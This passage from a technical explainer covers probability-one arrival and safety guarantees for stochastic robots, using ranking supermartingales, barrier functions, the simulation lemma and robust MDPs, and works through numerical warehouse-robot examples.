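In the noisy warehouse, the distance to the dock is such a score. From distance d, the average distance after one move is 0.9(d − 1) + 0.1d = d − 0.9, so ε = 0.9. The score only has to fall on average, not on every move.

This proves arrival roughly because a nonnegative score can't keep falling by a fixed amount. But the score falls only on average, so the proof has to rule out the possibility that some fraction of runs never arrive. Akshay and colleagues do this by defining a new total Y, which is the current score plus ε for every step taken before arrival. The average fall in the score at least cancels the added ε, so Y never rises on average. A nonnegative quantity that never rises on average is unlikely to get far above its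 starting value. The chance that Y ever reaches a level L is at most V(s₀)/L. The warehouse robot starts with a score of 3, so Y has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 300 and at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 30,000. On a run that never arrives, Y would pass every level, so such runs have probability zero.

A ranking supermartingale also limits the average arrival time. The score falls by at least ε on average with each step outside the goal, so the average number of steps is at most V(s₀)/ε. For the robot this bound is 3/0.9, or about 3.33 steps, which in this case equals the true average.

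The average arrival time can itself serve as the score. Write h(s) for the average number of steps from state s to the goal. It is zero at the goal, and for every other state

h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) h(s′),

where the sum covers all the possible next states. The score h therefore falls by exactly 1 per step on average. In the warehouse its values are about 3.33, 2.22 and 1.11 at distances 3, 2 and 1. If an engineer knows the transition probabilities of a finite MDP, finding h means solving one linear equation per state. (If the agent has only learned them from experience, a score that works in the learned model may fail in the real world.)

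Akshay and colleagues prove that a finite MDP with a fixed policy has a ranking supermartingale exactly when the agent reaches the goal with probability one from every state. If the model includes even one state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, no ranking supermartingale exists, because its value would have to keep falling there forever. This holds even if the agent can never get to that state from its starting point, but the modeler can then fix the problem by leaving out all the states that the agent cannot enter.

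### How long certain arrival can take

A probability of one says nothing about how long the agent will take, but the block argument gives an upper limit on the average. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest possible path to the goal from the state where that path is longest. In each block of D steps, the agent arrives with probability at least (p_min)^D, where p_min is a lower bound on every transition probability that is not zero. It therefore needs at most 1/(p_min)^D blocks on average, and Akshay and colleagues conclude that

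average arrival time ≤ D / (p_min)^D.

This bound can be exact. If the agent is one step from its goal and each attempt succeeds with probability one half, both sides equal 2.

For the warehouse robot, D is 3 and p_min is 0.1, the probability of a failed move. This gives a bound of 3,000 steps, far above the true average of 3.33. Using only the probabilities of moves toward the dock, which are all 0.9, would give a bound of 3/0.729, or about 4.1 steps.

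Sometimes, though, the expected time does grow exponentially, as in the formula. Suppose each card added to a house of cards stays up with probability one half, and otherwise the whole house collapses. The builder still finishes a house of n cards with probability one, but it takes 2^(n+1) − 2 placements on average. Ten cards need about 2,000 placements. Thirty need about 2.1 billion, which would take 68 years at one placement per second. The bound for thirty cards is about 32 billion, only 15 times the true average.

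Rare transitions can have a similar effect in worlds with very short paths. Akshay and colleagues tested two four-state loops. The average arrival time from the worst state is 20 steps when each forward move has a probability of about 0.1, and 200 steps when the probability is about 0.01. In a 100-state model, one rare transition raises the average to 10,666.7 steps. The agent arrives with probability one in all three cases, so the verdict is the same.

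### Adding a stairwell

Now suppose the robot's path runs beside an open stairwell. Each move takes it forward with probability 0.9, leaves it where it was with probability 0.099, and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.001. The robot cannot climb back up, so the bottom of the stairwell is a trap.

At each position the robot tries until it either moves forward or falls. The chance that it moves forward first is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or about 0.99889. It must do this three times, so its chance of ever docking is

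(0.9/0.901)³ ≈ 0.9967.

If someone carried the robot back upstairs after every fall, it would fall about 33 times in 10,000 trips, because each trip takes a little over three attempts on average and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall.

Giving the robot more than 10 steps adds at most one in a million to its chance of docking. Without the stairwell, the remaining failures were robots that hadn't arrived yet, but here almost all of them are robots that have fallen down the stairs. If the chance of a fall were one in a million per attempt, the robot would fall on only about three in a million trips, but it still wouldn't be certain to arrive. A test for probability one gives the same result for both stairwells, although the difference would matter to the robot's owner.

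The robot's chance of falling on each trip never drops below a fixed positive number, so by the same block argument, a robot that keeps repeating the trip will eventually fall with probability one. After 208 trips, about half of such robots would have fallen at least once.

Suppose the robot can also take a detour that avoids the stairwell. The detour takes five moves instead of three, and each move on it works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place.

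| Deadline | Chance of docking, past the stairwell | Chance of docking, by the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 0.988 | 0.590 |
| 8 steps | 0.9967 | 0.9950 |
| 9 steps | 0.9967 | 0.9991 |
| None | 0.9967 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes its chance of arriving by a deadline should go past the stairwell if the deadline is eight steps or fewer, and take the detour if it is nine or more. So an agent trained to meet a tight deadline may choose a route that is best for meeting the deadline but not certain to succeed even with unlimited time. The detour takes about 5.6 steps on average, 2.2 more than the original route without a stairwell.

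Nebel and Mattmüller present an algorithm that finds such a detour. It starts by treating every state as good. In each round it keeps only the states from which the goal is reachable using actions whose possible outcomes are all good states, and it stops when no more states drop out. The bottom of the stairwell drops out in the first round. The positions beside the stairwell drop out in the second, because a move from either might end at the bottom, which is no longer a good state. This assumes that the robot can't turn back once it has passed its starting position. The starting position remains good because of the detour, so the algorithm sends the robot that way. Without the detour, only the dock would remain, and the algorithm would report that no strong cyclic plan exists.

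### Infinitely many states

Several of these results depend on the number of states being finite. Suppose the warehouse is endless and the robot starts three positions from the dock. Its motor is unreliable, so each step moves it one position closer to the dock with probability p and one position farther away otherwise.

| p | Probability of ever docking | Average arrival time |
| --- | --- | --- |
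| 0.6 | 1 | 15 steps |
| 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |
| 0.4 | about 0.30 | Infinite, since most runs never arrive |

The possible transitions are the same in every row, but the answer depends on p, as it did in Katoen's infinite chain. When p is below one half, the robot tends to drift away, and its chance of ever docking is (p/(1 − p))³. It could still return from any position, so no position is a trap. The block proof fails because the robot can get arbitrarily far away, so no fixed number of steps gives it a positive minimum chance of docking from every position.

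In a finite system under a fixed policy, a run will, with probability one, reach either the goal or a state from which the goal can't be reached. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) calls any system with this property "decisive". The drifting robot's world isn't decisive, because on about 70% of runs the robot neither docks nor enters a trap.

A robot in a finite warehouse can still have an infinite state space. For example, suppose a robot is one move from its dock and its wheels wear down with every attempt, so that the first attempt works with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. The state has to include the number of attempts so far, which has no upper limit. The next attempt can always succeed, but the chance that the robot ever reaches the dock is only one half, because the probability that every attempt fails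 is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

In the middle row of the table, where p = 0.5, the robot is certain to dock eventually, but no ranking supermartingale can prove it, because one would imply a finite average arrival time and here the average is infinite. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) reports that an earlier rule also failed on this random walk because it put an upper limit on the score.

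Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana solve the problem with two functions that must satisfy some compatibility conditions. One is a score without an upper limit that never rises on average, and the other shows that every state the program can reach has some finite path to the end. For the walk at p = 0.5, the distance to the dock can serve as both functions. It never rises on average, so the robot's chance of ever getting 300 positions away is at most 3/300, or 1%. There are finitely many positions closer than that, so by the block argument the robot must eventually either dock or get 300 positions away. It therefore docks with probability at least 99%. Replacing 300 with larger numbers brings this lower bound as close to one as desired, so the probability must equal one.

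Every program in this setting that stops with probability one has a suitable pair of functions. The proof of this settled a question that had been open for 40 years. It covers random choices among separate alternatives but not continuous noise, such as a gust of wind that can have any strength.

This still matters in practice, even though every real warehouse has walls. If a wall stands 30 positions from the dock, a robot at the wall that tries to move farther away stays where it is. The number of states is now finite, and with p = 0.4 the robot docks with probability one, compared with about 0.30 in the endless warehouse. But it needs about two million steps on average, and someone who watched the first few hundred would usually see no difference between the two warehouses.

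## Staying within safe limits when disturbances have no upper bound

Extra time helps a robot that only has to reach its dock, because it can keep trying. But if the robot must also stay within safe limits, such as the edges of a walkway, it risks leaving them at every step, so the chance that it will have left them at some point grows with time.

The problem is hardest to avoid when the disturbances are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell curve. Engineers often use this curve to model rough ground, wind and sensor errors. The curve never reaches zero, so a push of any size has a positive probability at every step.

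### Why the robot eventually leaves

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a simple example. A robot on a line is safe between −1 and 1. At each step the controller can place it anywhere, and then a Gaussian push with a standard deviation of 1 moves it. The best choice is the middle, but even from there the push takes the robot outside about 32% of the time. Its chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%.

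The conclusion also holds for weaker pushes, though the numbers change. Suppose a robot on a path one meter wide returns to the center line ten times a second, and each time a random push then moves it sideways.

| Standard deviation of the push | Chance of leaving, per step | Average time before leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cm | 0.32 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 cm | 6 in 10 million | 2 days |
| 5 cm | 1.5 in 10²³ | 200 trillion years |

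In every row, the robot leaves the path with probability one if it runs forever. No controller can prevent this, because the chance of leaving at each step never drops below some fixed positive number, as with the robot that kept making trips past the stairwell. In the last row, though, this is not a practical concern.

The argument requires a bounded safe set. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states the conclusion without that condition, which makes it too broad. For example, a robot that only has to avoid a cliff can move farther from it at every step and may never fall. It still can't be safe with probability one, because the first disturbance could push it over the edge.

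Researchers therefore usually set a time limit and ask for the exit probability, the chance that the robot leaves its safe set within K steps.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h gives each state a safety margin, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot y meters from the center of a path one meter wide, a suitable choice is h = 0.25 − y². Without noise, the designer requires that

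h(next state) ≥ α h(current state),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.99, the robot may use up at most 1% of its remaining margin at each step. After k steps it has at least α^k times its original margin, so it never leaves. A safety filter enforces the rule by changing the robot's intended action as little as possible.

Gaussian noise makes this rule impossible to guarantee at every step. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require it only on average:

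E[h(next state)] ≥ α h(current state).

Let M be the largest value that h can take and x₀ the starting state. The proof tracks the quantity

W_k = M/α^K − h(x_k)/α^k.

Up to step K, W is never negative, because h is at most M. It also never rises on average, because dividing by α^k cancels the permitted loss of margin. If the robot leaves the safe set, h is negative and W exceeds M/α^K. As in the proof for ranking supermartingales, the chance of this is at most the starting value of W divided by that level (a result called Ville's inequality), so

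P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − α^K h(x₀)/M.

The 2023 paper also gives versions of its result for when the average condition holds only up to a constant, and for the chance of going beyond the edge by more than a chosen amount.

Cosner and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, walking along a path 7 meters long and 1 meter wide. They added Gaussian disturbances to its position and velocity to represent uneven ground. They ran 50 trials with each of three controllers: one that ignored the edges, one with a standard safety filter that ignored the disturbances, and one with their own filter. Both filters used α = 0.99.

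Their filter adds a correction because noise lowers the average margin even when it pushes equally to both sides. When the margin is h = 0.25 − y², the average loss equals the variance of the sideways push. They estimated the correction from 15 minutes of walking data. The controller without a filter went farthest outside the path, and the one with their filter had the fewest and smallest violations.

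### A valid bound can be nearly useless

Suppose the robot starts at the safest possible point, so h(x₀) = M. The bound is then 1 − α^K.

| Steps | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 | α = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.63 | 0.095 |

With α = 0.999 and K = 1,000, the theorem's upper bound on the exit probability is 0.63, for a run that lasts only 100 seconds at ten steps a second. At the α used for the four-legged robot, the bound passes one half after 69 steps. A smaller starting margin weakens the bound further. If the robot starts with half the maximum margin, the bound is already 0.5 at step zero, when the robot is certainly inside the safe limits.

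The noise limits how close to 1 the designer can set α. On the one-meter path, α = 0.999 is the best value when the sideways push has a standard deviation of about 1.6 cm. A robot that returned to the center at every step would leave the path only after a push of more than 30 standard deviations. Its true exit probability over 1,000 steps is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, but the bound is still 0.63.

However, the formula can't be improved without more information. Another robot might stay exactly at the center with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise get knocked just over the edge. Its actual probability of leaving within 1,000 steps is 0.63, but its average margin after a step is almost the same as the first robot's, so a condition on the average can't distinguish them.

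### Tighter bounds for a limited time

Cosner and colleagues (2024) also use the variance of h at each step and the most that h can fall below its expected value in one step. An older result called Freedman's inequality turns these into a bound that is often much tighter. With α = 0.999 and K = 1,000 again, if the standard deviation of h at each step is 0.3% of M and h never falls more than 5% of M below its expected value, the bound drops from 0.63 to about 0.008. The bound no longer covers the robot that occasionally gets knocked off the path, because that robot's margin can fall by 100% in one step.

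Gaussian noise has no upper bound, so it doesn't directly meet this condition. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for Gaussian noise by combining a limit on the variance with a limit on the probability of very large disturbances.

*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) instead replaces the straight-line score in the proof with a square or an exponential, both of which can be very small when the robot starts well inside its limits. On a simulated inverted pendulum over 100 steps, the 2023 method gave an upper bound of 21.1% on the chance of leaving the limits. The square lowered it to 0.16% and the exponential to 0.10%. Scaling up the exponential tightens the bound further but leaves the controller fewer permitted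 actions.

Some bounds come close to simulated results. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves at least a 96% chance of avoiding an obstacle for 50 steps under Gaussian noise, and 98.8% of 500 simulated runs avoided it.

Mestres and colleagues require the margin condition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, rather than on average, so the chance of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − δ)^K. To guarantee 99% safety this way, δ can be at most about 1 in 2,000 for 20 steps, or about 1 in 3.6 million for an hour at ten steps a second. Their simulations used δ = 0.1 over 20 steps. That guarantee allows up to 88% of runs to be unsafe, but far fewer were.

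When the noise is estimated from samples, the guarantee also needs a confidence level, because an unlucky sample could make the noise look milder than it is. This level was 80% in the simulations. One of the sample-based filters also ran on a real four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp, using data from 5,000 earlier steps. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs, while the controllers that ignored the noise failed consistently.

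A real robot also has to estimate where it is. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) shrinks the safe set by a margin for estimation error, then adds to the exit bound the probability that the error ever exceeds that margin during the run. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) divides the risk similarly and notes that long runs and uncertain predictions inevitably loosen the result.

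All these methods give an upper bound on the exit probability, so a high bound could mean either a dangerous robot or a weak proof. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) adds an upper bound on the probability of staying safe, and if that bound is low, the robot is dangerous.

### A probability-one theorem that was wrong

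The results above divide time into steps. In continuous time, the usual model of noise is Brownian motion, in which a particle moves randomly but never jumps. This kind of noise can't make a robot jump past a safe limit, so a controller that reacts instantly might always be able to keep the robot within its limits.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) claimed a simple way to keep a system safe under unbounded disturbances. The method uses a "zero" control barrier function, a margin h that falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Clark's Theorem 3 is that if the average rate of change of h is always at least −h, the system stays safe forever with probability one. This is true without noise, because h can shrink no faster than e^(−t) and so never becomes negative. Clark also reported that the method kept several simulated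 agents from colliding.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the theorem is false. By then at least five other papers had used the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues cite a comment on the theorem that So and Fan published in *Automatica* in 2025, four years after the original.

The counterexample is Brownian motion with no control. Let the particle's position be x, let every x ≥ 0 be safe, and let h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. But a particle that starts at zero has an even chance of being negative at any given later time. Starting farther inside the safe region only delays the failure. A standard Brownian particle that starts at 1 has a 0.32 probability of crossing the edge by time 1 and a 0.92 probability by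 time 100.

The mistake was in a proof by induction. Clark divided time into alternating intervals, according to whether h was above or below a small threshold, and showed that a useful inequality carried over from each interval to the next. This proves the inequality for all time only if the intervals cover all time. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in an instant. For their example, So and colleagues proved that all the crossing times after the start coincide. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many intervals of zero length without getting past that moment.

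### What the repair costs

Clark's paper also used a "reciprocal" barrier, a function B that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region, such as 1/h. The safety proof for this barrier used the same faulty induction, but So and colleagues found no counterexample and proved the result another way. Roughly, the controller limits how fast B can grow on average, so the chance that B has passed a given level by any fixed time approaches zero as the level rises. The chance that B has become infinite is therefore zero, and the system stays safe with probability one.

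Choosing B = 1/h also gives a corrected condition for h. It keeps the original kind of requirement but adds that the controller must push the system away from the edge at an average speed of about σ²/h, where σ² is the variance that the noise adds to h per unit of time. Suppose h is a robot's distance to the edge and noise alone would move the robot by about 10 cm in a second. The robot must then retreat at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the edge, at 1 m/s from 1 cm, and at 100 m/s from 0.1 mm.

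Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) had already pointed out this drawback in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*. In their one-dimensional example, a reciprocal barrier needs only a limited control input without noise but an unlimited one with it. They proposed a compromise that demands less control near the edge of the safe region but no longer guarantees safety with probability one.

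A push that grows without limit near the edge can still fail to keep the system from reaching it if the push grows too slowly. In a case studied by So and colleagues, the push is proportional to 1/h^p and the noise stays equally strong near the edge. If p is below 1, as with a push of 1/√h, the system has a positive chance of reaching the edge. If p is above 1, it never does. At p = 1, the push must be at least σ²/(2h) to keep the system from reaching the edge.

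A real motor has a maximum force, so it can't supply any of the pushes that work. Also, a digital controller acts only at intervals, and between two actions Brownian noise can move the robot any distance, with some probability. That brings back the problem of Gaussian pushes in discrete steps.

### If disturbances do have a limit

An engineer could reasonably object that no real gust is infinitely strong and that the Gaussian curve is only a convenient approximation. If no push on the one-meter path can exceed 30 cm, a robot that returns to the center at every step will never leave the path, however long it runs. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that guaranteed safety is possible in special cases such as limited noise, but not for unlimited noise in general.

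The limit on the size of the pushes has to be small enough for the space available. If pushes on this path were equally likely to be any size up to 60 cm in either direction, the robot would have at least a one-in-six chance of leaving the path at each step.

The controller also has to allow for pushes that add up. Cosner and colleagues (2024) show that if a controller meets the average condition, and its margin h never falls more than δ below its expected value in one step, then h stays above −δ/(1 − α) with probability one. The robot may therefore go some way past the edge. If h is the distance to the edge and δ is 1 cm, the robot may overshoot by up to 1 meter when α = 0.99, or by up to 10 cm when α = 0.9. The designer can move the barrier inward by that distance, if there is room. In one of their simulations with α = 0.99, the worst-case region extended 100 times as far past the edge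 as the largest single push.

A limit on disturbances is a claim about every future disturbance under the stated operating conditions. Past data can't establish this claim, because the largest push so far may not be the largest possible. If an engineer has recorded 5,000 independent pushes from the same source, the next one has a 1 in 5,001 chance of being larger than all of them. Mestres and colleagues consider known limits uncommon in practice and say that such limits lead to overly cautious controllers. But using the Gaussian model also means accepting a claim about rare events, because it assigns a precise probability to a push of ten standard deviations, and nobody has measured that probability.

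An engineer can combine the two approaches by designing for a limit on the size of each push and bounding the chance that some push exceeds it. If the robot is safe whenever every push stays below b, its exit probability over K steps is at most K times the chance that a single push exceeds b. If that chance is one in ten million, the exit probability over an hour at ten steps a second is at most 0.36%. This bound holds even if large pushes come in clusters, but someone still has to justify the one-in-ten-million figure.

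## How accurate the learned model must be

An and colleagues' guarantee for a deterministic world assumes that the learned model predicts every one-step reward correctly. This assumption is too weak, because a model can satisfy it and still be wrong about where actions lead. Suppose a robot can turn left into a corridor that leads to its dock, or right into a corridor with no way out. Neither corridor gives a reward, so a model that swaps them still predicts every one-step reward correctly. But a robot that plans with this model will turn right to reach the dock and get stuck.

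The proof requires the model to predict the total reward of whole plans, but not exactly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if every predicted total is within ε of the true one, the planner still picks the best plan as long as that plan's true total is more than 2ε above the next best. If the best plan through the goal earns 10 and the best plan that misses it earns 5, the model can misjudge each total by any amount less than 2.5 and the robot will still head for the goal. Raising the reward at the goal widens this margin, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about which plans reach the goal, because the error then grows with the reward.

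### How errors grow over a plan

A planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so it feeds back the errors too. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the result for deterministic dynamics. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and two nearby positions can end up at most L times as far apart after one step. After t steps, the predicted position is off by at most

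ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

With a one-step error of 1 cm, this gives:

| L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 455 m |

L is below 1 for a robot that steers back toward a marked line, because its steering shrinks any difference, and above 1 for a robot balancing a pole. Replanning at every step helps because each new plan starts from the robot's observed position rather than its predicted one, but it can't undo a step into a trap.

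### The simulation lemma

In a stochastic world, the model has to predict probabilities. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the standard result, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The lemma assumes that the model has the same states as the true MDP, and that each of its transition probabilities and average rewards is within α of the true value. If α is below a constant times (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return, the model predicts a policy's return to within ε.

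Lobel and Parr (2024) sharpen this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. In each state, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and learned probabilities of every next state. Let e be the largest such share in any state.

Now imagine the robot and its model running side by side. At each step they can make the same move with probability at least 1 − e, so after J steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^J. The true and predicted chances of docking by step J therefore differ by at most

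1 − (1 − e)^J,

which is never more than Je.

Suppose the model of the noisy warehouse has moves working with probability 0.9, but the true figure is 0.89. Then e = 0.01.

| Deadline | Predicted chance of docking | True chance | Actual error | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 5 steps | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| 10 steps | 0.9999996 | 0.9999992 | 0.0000004 | 0.096 |
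| 100 steps | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.63 |

An engineer who knows only that e is at most 0.01 can subtract the bound from the prediction. This guarantees that the robot docks by step 5 with probability at least 0.942. The same subtraction gives only 0.904 for step 10, but a robot that has docked by step 5 has also docked by step 10, so the engineer can use 0.942 for step 10 too.

The bound is loose here because a robot that falls behind its model's prediction soon catches up. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound can't be improved in general, using two worlds. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. The only difference in the other is that, at each step, the agent has probability e of moving to a state that has no reward and that it can never leave. The worst case for the lemma is therefore a model that omits a small chance of entering a trap. With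 e = 0.001, the agent has a 63% chance of being in the trap after 1,000 steps, while that chance is zero in the model.

They also correct a flaw in the usual form of the lemma for discounted rewards, which adds up the errors and so can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. If γ = 0.99, e = 0.01, the model's rewards are correct, and each reward is at most 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100. The older bound on the error is 99, and theirs is about 50.

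Both versions use the worst error in any state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead adds up the errors along the path the policy takes in the real world, so the model can be badly wrong about places the robot never goes.

### Carrying a proof of arrival over to the real world

The simulation lemma weakens as the deadline grows, so it can't show that a robot is certain to arrive eventually. Akshay and colleagues prove a separate transfer theorem for that, using a ranking supermartingale, the score V that falls on average at every step outside the goal. An engineer who has only a learned model can find a score that falls this way in the model, and the theorem gives a condition under which the same score also does so in the real world.

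Let η be the total model error, the sum of |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| over all states, actions and next states. Let B be the largest value of V, and suppose that V falls by at least ε′ per step on average in the learned model. The theorem requires that

η < ε′/B.

The proof takes only a few lines. In any state, the true and learned averages of V at the next step differ by

Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) ≤ B × Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ Bη.

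The learned average is at most V(s) − ε′, so the true average is at most V(s) − (ε′ − Bη). If η is below ε′/B, then ε′ − Bη is positive, and V still falls by at least that amount on average.

For the warehouse robot, V can be the average arrival time in the learned model. Its largest value is 3.33 and it falls by 1 per step, so the total error must stay below 0.3. If the model is equally wrong about all three positions, the true probability that a move works can be anything above 0.85. The theorem also limits the real arrival time. If the total error is at most 0.15, V still falls by at least 0.5 per step, and the robot takes at most 6.7 steps on average.

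The same score works far beyond this limit. Its values differ by about 1.11 between adjacent positions, so if a move works with probability p, the score falls by about 1.11p per step on average. This average decrease is above zero for every positive p, even 0.01.

The theorem is stricter than it needs to be because it multiplies the model's total error by the largest value of V anywhere. The proof needs only the error in one state at a time. The effect of that error depends on how much V varies among the possible next states, not on how large V is, because the true and learned probabilities each add up to 1. Using each state's error separately and measuring V from the middle of its range would already extend the guarantee to any p above 0.6.

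Akshay and colleagues tested the condition on seven small models. For each one, they computed V on a "learned" version and then changed the probabilities slightly to create a "true" version.

| Model | Total error η | Largest value B | Fall guaranteed by the theorem, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop, all forward moves about 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
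| Loop, one forward move about 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Loop, all forward moves about 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Five states without loops | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Six-state chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition fails in three of the seven models, but the score remains valid in all of them. So a failed condition doesn't mean that the robot might never arrive. It does mean that the engineer has no proof that it will, because computing the last column requires the true probabilities, and the theorem is needed only when those are unknown.

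The requirement is much stricter if an engineer wants to know in advance how accurate the model must be. For the theorem to apply, η must be below (p_min/2)^D/D, where p_min is a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability and D is the length of the longest of the shortest paths to the goal. In the warehouse, p_min is 0.1 and D is 3, so the total error must be below about 0.00004 instead of 0.3.

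### A stairwell missing from the model

The transfer theorem assumes that the learned model has the same states as the real world. Suppose the robot's path runs beside the open stairwell, where each attempted move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall, but the model has no state for the bottom of the stairwell. In the model, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The model's total error is 0.006, one-fiftieth of the limit of 0.3, so someone who overlooked the assumption would wrongly conclude that the robot is certain to dock.

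The table compares this model with four possible worlds.

| Real world | Total model error | Chance of docking by step 10 | Chance of ever docking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the model describes | 0 | 0.9999996 | 1 |
| Moves work 8 times in 10 | 0.6 | 0.99992 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall per attempt | 0.006 | 0.9967 | 0.9967 |
| 1 in a million chance of a fall per attempt | 0.000006 | 0.999996 | 0.999997 |

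In the second row, the model gets the size of a probability badly wrong, but the robot is still certain to dock eventually. The model in the last two rows is wrong about what is possible, so the claim that the robot will eventually dock with probability one is false, however small the error. The guarantee that the robot will dock by step 10 with probability at least 0.99 holds in every row.

Over endless repeated trips, the chance of never falling is zero in both of those worlds, but the model says it is one.

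A model that includes the bottom of the stairwell can't give this false assurance, because a trap rules out any ranking supermartingale. But modelers are allowed to leave out states that the agent cannot enter, so if they infer from the robot's records that it never falls, they might leave out the bottom of the stairwell.

The opposite mistake is to treat an impossible transition as possible. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that if every nonexistent transition gets a tiny positive probability, every policy reaches the target with probability one and the original problem disappears. Many neural networks do this automatically, because their output layer gives every outcome some positive probability. If a model gives the fallen robot a one-in-a-million chance per step of getting back upstairs, it predicts that the robot will eventually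 dock with probability one. The mistake shows up in the average arrival time, which jumps from 3.3 steps to about 3,300.

If a finite model correctly lists which transitions are possible, errors in their probabilities don't affect whether the agent will eventually reach its goal with probability 1. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that this also holds when the probabilities depend on unknown parameters, as long as the same transitions are possible for every permitted value of those parameters.

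### Planning for a range of models

Instead of trusting a single estimate of each probability, an engineer can plan for every value within a range. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey this approach in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. An imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities from the permitted ranges, and the planner chooses the action that does best against the opponent's worst choice. To find the chance of reaching a goal by a deadline, the planner sets V to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then applies the following rule outside the goal once for each available step:

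new V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

In an interval model, each probability has its own range and the minimum is easy to find. The opponent gives every outcome its lowest permitted probability, then distributes the rest, starting with the outcome worst for the robot. Suppose a move works with probability 0.85 to 0.95, leaves the robot in place with probability 0.05 to 0.15, and tips it down the stairs with probability 0 to 0.002. The lowest values add up to 0.90. Of the remaining 0.10, the opponent gives 0.002 to the fall and 0.098 to staying in place. Even in this worst case, the robot docks by step 5 with probability at least 0.967, and eventually with probability at least 0.992.

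The probability range for the fall starts at zero, which the survey's definition of an interval model doesn't allow, because each transition must either be impossible or have a lowest probability above zero. Suilen and colleagues explain that this restriction keeps the calculation manageable for objectives where the first step is to find the states that can reach the target, and they cite methods that avoid it. Robust planning in its usual form therefore allows for errors in the transition probabilities but assumes that the list of possible transitions is correct.

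The worst-case calculation can also be too cautious, because the opponent usually chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard and returns, with one attempt each way, and an unknown wind raises its chance of success in one direction and lowers it in the other. The two chances are 0.8 + w and 0.8 − w, where w is between −0.1 and 0.1. An opponent who chooses separately sets both to 0.7, which gives a 49% chance of completing the trip. But the same wind can't lower both chances, so the true chance of completing the trip is 0.64 − w², which is at least 63%.

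A parametric model keeps such links by making several probabilities depend on the same unknown number, but the calculations are often harder. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) extend proofs based on supermartingales to these models, including those with continuous positions and actions. They treat the unknown number as part of the state that never changes, so one formula can cover a range of values. In the warehouse without a stairwell, for example, the score "distance divided by p" falls by exactly 1 per step on average for every p above zero.

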